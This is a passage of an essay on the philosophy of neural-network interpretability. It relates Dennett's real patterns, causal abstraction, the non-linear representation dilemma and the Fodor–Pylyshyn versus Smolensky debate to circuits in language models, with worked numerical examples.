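The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a position between realism and mere usefulness in *Real Patterns* (1991). He proposed that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item, even if the description has errors that need correcting. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid in which simple rules turn cells on and off. A shape of five cells called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The rules are defined only for cells, but someone who recognizes a glider can predict at a glance what would otherwise require calculating many cells. This prediction is risky, because the glider may run into another shape.

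An invented example shows how this might apply to circuits. A model makes 1,000 choices between two equally common answers, so listing them takes 1,000 bits. If a circuit predicts the choices with an error rate e, correcting its errors takes about

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per choice.

| Description | Bits to state it | Error rate | Bits to correct it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
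| List of answers | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Small circuit | 200 | 10% | 469 | 669 |
| Larger circuit | 400 | 5% | 286 | 686 |

Both circuits capture a real pattern, since each gives a total well below 1,000. A random set of edges would usually not compress anything. The two circuits differ in how they trade simplicity against accuracy, and Dennett accepted that there may be no further fact about which trade-off is right. On this view, one behavior could have several circuits without those circuits being fictions.

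A description can compress a model's outputs without explaining how the model produces them. The rule "Choose the name that occurs once" predicts GPT-2 small's preference on nearly all of the sentences about Mary and John, but it doesn't refer to any attention heads. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related point about zip files, which compress data without obviously helping anyone understand it.

Patterns are evidence for circuits only if the data include the effects of interventions. The formula for the S-inhibition heads does well by this standard, because its two coefficients are enough to predict the effects of many different changes to the heads' signals. The compensating neurons on ordinary text do less well so far, because a different group responds on each token and no one has found a short rule that predicts which group it will be.

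### Mechanisms whose parts are spread out

Dennett's account does not specify how a pattern must correspond to its causes. The theory of causal abstraction does. It compares a detailed causal model L, such as a neural network, with a simpler one H, such as an algorithm. Let i be an intervention on the network and ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm. Let τ translate a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention that ω covers,

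τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and translating the result into the algorithm's variables gives the same state as making the matching change to the algorithm. In the simplest version, constructive abstraction, each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a group of network components, and the groups do not overlap.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have used to test abstract thought in infants and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the relation within each pair, same or different, is the same for both. An obvious algorithm first judges each pair separately, which gives B₁ and B₂, and then answers "yes" if the two judgments match. Here is a simplified version of their network for this task, where each input x is 0 or 1:

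h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|

The answer is "yes" if y is 0. B₁ is "same" when h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Neither neuron is enough by itself. For example, h₁ is 0 for both the matching pair (0, 0) and the non-matching pair (0, 1).

We can test the match on the inputs 0, 0, 0, 1. The two inputs in the first pair are the same and those in the second are different, so y = |0 − 1| = 1 and the answer is "no". Copying h₁ and h₂ from a run in which the first pair is (1, 0) makes h₁ equal to 1, so y = |1 − 1| = 0 and the answer becomes "yes". The algorithm predicts this, because changing B₁ to "different" makes the two judgments match.

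Trained networks rarely have such a simple structure. In a network that had learned this task, researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. They found a match after rotating a layer's activation space, which means describing the same activations along different axes.

A small example shows why that can help. Suppose a layer stores two variables in two neurons as follows:

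n₁ = b₁ + b₂ and n₂ = b₁ − b₂

If b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0, both neurons are 1. Setting n₁ to 0 gives the neurons the values they would have if b₁ were 0.5 and b₂ were −0.5, so ablating one neuron changes both variables. But adding 1 to both neurons raises b₁ by 1 and leaves b₂ unchanged. The variables are separate parts in Woodward's sense because a researcher can change either one alone, even though each neuron carries both.

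Ablating neurons or heads can therefore give messy results even when the network has a simple mechanism at a higher level. This helps realists, who can look for natural divisions among directions instead of components. It also suits pluralists, because a description of the neurons and a description of the algorithm can both be correct for the same network.

### When the translation does the work

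The danger is that researchers can find a mechanism anywhere if the translation is flexible enough. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task. One component, D₁, records whether the first pair is the same, but nothing uses it. Another, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D₂.

A translation can still recover both judgments from this circuit. It defines B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as "same" whenever D₁ and D₂ agree. This always gives the right value, because if the first pair is the same and the answer is "yes", the second pair must be the same too. But to set B₁ to "same", a researcher must fix D₁ and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that compares only the last two inputs. With enough such replacements, the circuit matches the algorithm under every intervention, even though it never uses the first judgment to reach its answer.

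Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the translation can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers. They also assume that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and has states that lead to every possible output. Roughly, the last two assumptions let the translation compute any intermediate value from the input and then select a state that produces the output the algorithm requires.

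Their experiments show that this also happens in practice. They trained translations to match Pythia models with an algorithm for indirect object identification that has one intermediate variable for the order of the names. The matches were perfect even in models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task at all, so the translation must have supplied the computation they lacked. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex translation made it match the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training.

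One remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. These came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, so the match reflected what the model had learned much more closely. But Sutter and colleagues found that even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can contribute something the network lacks.

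The restriction may also exclude real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, each symbol has its own direction, and the order of magnitude along that direction encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. For the sequence A B A, the value along A's direction might be 1 + 0.01 and the value along B's direction might be 0.1. Both occurrences of A lie on the same line, so a linear translation cannot separate them. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

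Their own response is to keep the permissive definition of what it means to implement an algorithm but deny that every implemented algorithm explains much. They concede that unrestricted translations look impeccable if only control matters, since a researcher can still change each variable separately. But such translations may lack predictive power on new inputs. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing two judgments, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down.

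The results from Sutter and colleagues fit this standard. When they tested a translation on sentences with names it had not been trained on, it no longer matched the algorithm well. Researchers can therefore use prediction to separate at least some genuine mechanisms from invented ones, but only by degrees, and the result depends on which new inputs they try. Pluralists can easily accept this, but realists will want to know what makes the good predictions possible.

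### What classical structure requires

A network that implements an algorithm may seem to be a conventional symbol-processing computer underneath. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn set out what this would take in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). In a classical system, complex representations have constituents, so whenever the system represents that John loves Mary, it also contains representations of John, of loving and of Mary as parts. Its operations also depend on the structure of representations. A rule that infers P from "P and Q" applies because of the expression's form, whatever P and Q are.

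Fodor and Pylyshyn used these two properties to explain why people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that a neural network model could explain this ability only if it implemented a classical system.

Paul Smolensky replied that networks can represent structure without containing symbols that do the causal work. In his scheme, a vector for each constituent, called a filler, combines with a vector for its role:

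representation = filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Suppose the fillers are single numbers, 3 for John and 5 for Mary, and the roles are (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the beloved. Then

John loves Mary: 3 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1) = (8, −2)

Mary loves John: 5 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1) = (8, 2)

No entry stands for John, but half the sum of the two entries always gives the lover's value, which is 3 in the first case and 5 in the second. The recovery is exact here because the two roles are perpendicular. If a network represents more roles than it has dimensions, the roles interfere and the recovered values are only approximate. Smolensky compared symbolic descriptions to Newtonian mechanics, which is accurate enough for many purposes although quantum mechanics gives the exact laws.

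Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a constituent recoverable from a vector need not be present in it, and so need not cause anything. Causal abstraction offers a partial answer. In a representation of who loves whom, if changing the lover while keeping the beloved fixed has the right effect on everything the network does next, then the lover makes a causal difference even though no single entry in the vector stands for it. This answer requires the mapping between vector and constituents to be simple enough that it doesn't supply the structure itself.

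A circuit is a subgraph that produces a behavior. This definition presupposes that the network has parts worth separating, but it doesn't require constituents or operations that respond to them, so a circuit need not have classical structure. The language of circuit analysis still sounds classical; for example, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes circuits as program-like and compares the residual stream to an addressable memory that attention heads read from and write to.

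### Redundant classical machines

Engineers build classical computers that survive the loss of a part. A safety-critical system may run one program on three processors and accept whatever answer at least two of them give. If each processor fails independently with a probability of 1%, the chance that two or more fail together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

In a computer with redundant processors, disabling any one of them leaves the output unchanged, just as ablating one of several redundant attention heads may. Yet each processor can be running a classical program, which builds expressions out of constituents and applies rules to them. We can therefore learn from the lesion how the system responds to damage, but not whether its program is classical.

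The backups in GPT-2 small are not exact copies of the name movers, but this doesn't count against classical structure. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write different programs for the same job, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the others, and all of those programs can be classical.

Millière and Buckner recall that early connectionists disabled nodes at random to show that networks, like brains, lose performance gradually when damaged. Such results helped make neural networks appealing as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that resistance to damage depends on how an architecture is implemented. The same answer applies to self-repair in transformers. Self-repair could count against the idea that each symbol or rule has one fixed location, but classicism does not require that.

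### Discrete circuits without constituents

The reverse inference, from discrete circuits to classical structure, also fails. The clearest counterexample is the small bracket-matching circuit. It responds to nesting, a structural property of the text, by comparing an average with a threshold. Unlike a classical parser, it does not build a representation of the outer list with the inner list as a part, and it can lose track of the nesting when the list is long.

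The algorithm for comparing two pairs is more abstract, and some researchers had argued that such tasks need a symbolic architecture. But its intermediate variable B₁ records only whether the first two objects match. It does not represent the objects themselves, and the last step would work the same way if B₁ came from a comparison of two sounds. Finding this algorithm in a trained network is evidence for separate steps, but not for constituents.

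Researchers can write a discrete program in a language called RASP and compile it into a transformer's weights, as Millière and Buckner describe. This shows that the architecture can run such programs, but not that training produces them. A compiled program also need not have constituents. The one that Miller and colleagues tested, for example, only calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x".

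Induction heads come closer to the classical picture, because they seem to apply one copying rule to many different tokens. But the rule depends on the order of tokens in a sequence, and it can work without representing any phrase as a whole made up of parts. Millière and Buckner add that the earlier token only has to be similar enough to the current one, so the match is a matter of degree. This kind of matching seems more like Smolensky's approximate rules than Fodor and Pylyshyn's exact ones.

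### Evidence that would bear on the classical claim

Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical requirement concerns how representations combine. The experiments on joining circuits combined the components that perform two tasks, so they do not test that requirement. A network could have interchangeable subroutines that work only on simple values, or it could build complex representations with components that cannot be separated.

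In a more direct test, researchers would take the model's representation of a phrase such as "the friend of Mary", look for the part that stands for Mary, and replace it with the part for Anne from another sentence. If Mary is a constituent, everything the model later does with the phrase should change as if the text had said "the friend of Anne". This should hold for names the researchers did not use to find the part and, after allowing for the change of role, when Anne was the subject of the other sentence. If the replacement worked only for familiar names in familiar roles, the model would more likely be storing many specific associations.

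Structure-sensitive operations need a separate test. Suppose researchers find the components that identify the owner in "Mary's dog". The same components should find the right owner in "Mary's brother's dog", where the owner is named by a phrase rather than a single word. They should keep working as the phrase gets longer, at least until the model reaches some memory limit. A model that used a new set of components for each length could answer correctly without having one rule that applies to phrases of any length.

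Passing both tests would not settle the dispute with Smolensky, because his networks could pass them approximately. The remaining evidence would have to come from errors. If symbolic rules are only approximations, the model should make more mistakes as more constituents share the same space, and it should most often confuse those whose vectors overlap most. A classical machine with unreliable hardware might make similar mistakes, so researchers would have to test whether the vectors predict the errors better than symbolic rules with random noise do.

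Existing results fall well short of this. The name-selecting features that Li and Subramani found to vary between prompts could reflect one rule applied to different names, or a collection of separate habits. The most relevant work may be on entity binding, keeping track of which property belongs to which person or object. Geiger and colleagues list it among the tasks where researchers have used linear methods to look for an algorithm's variables. Any system that represents who loves whom has to do this kind of binding, but it could use either Fodor and Pylyshyn's constituents or Smolensky's roles and fillers.
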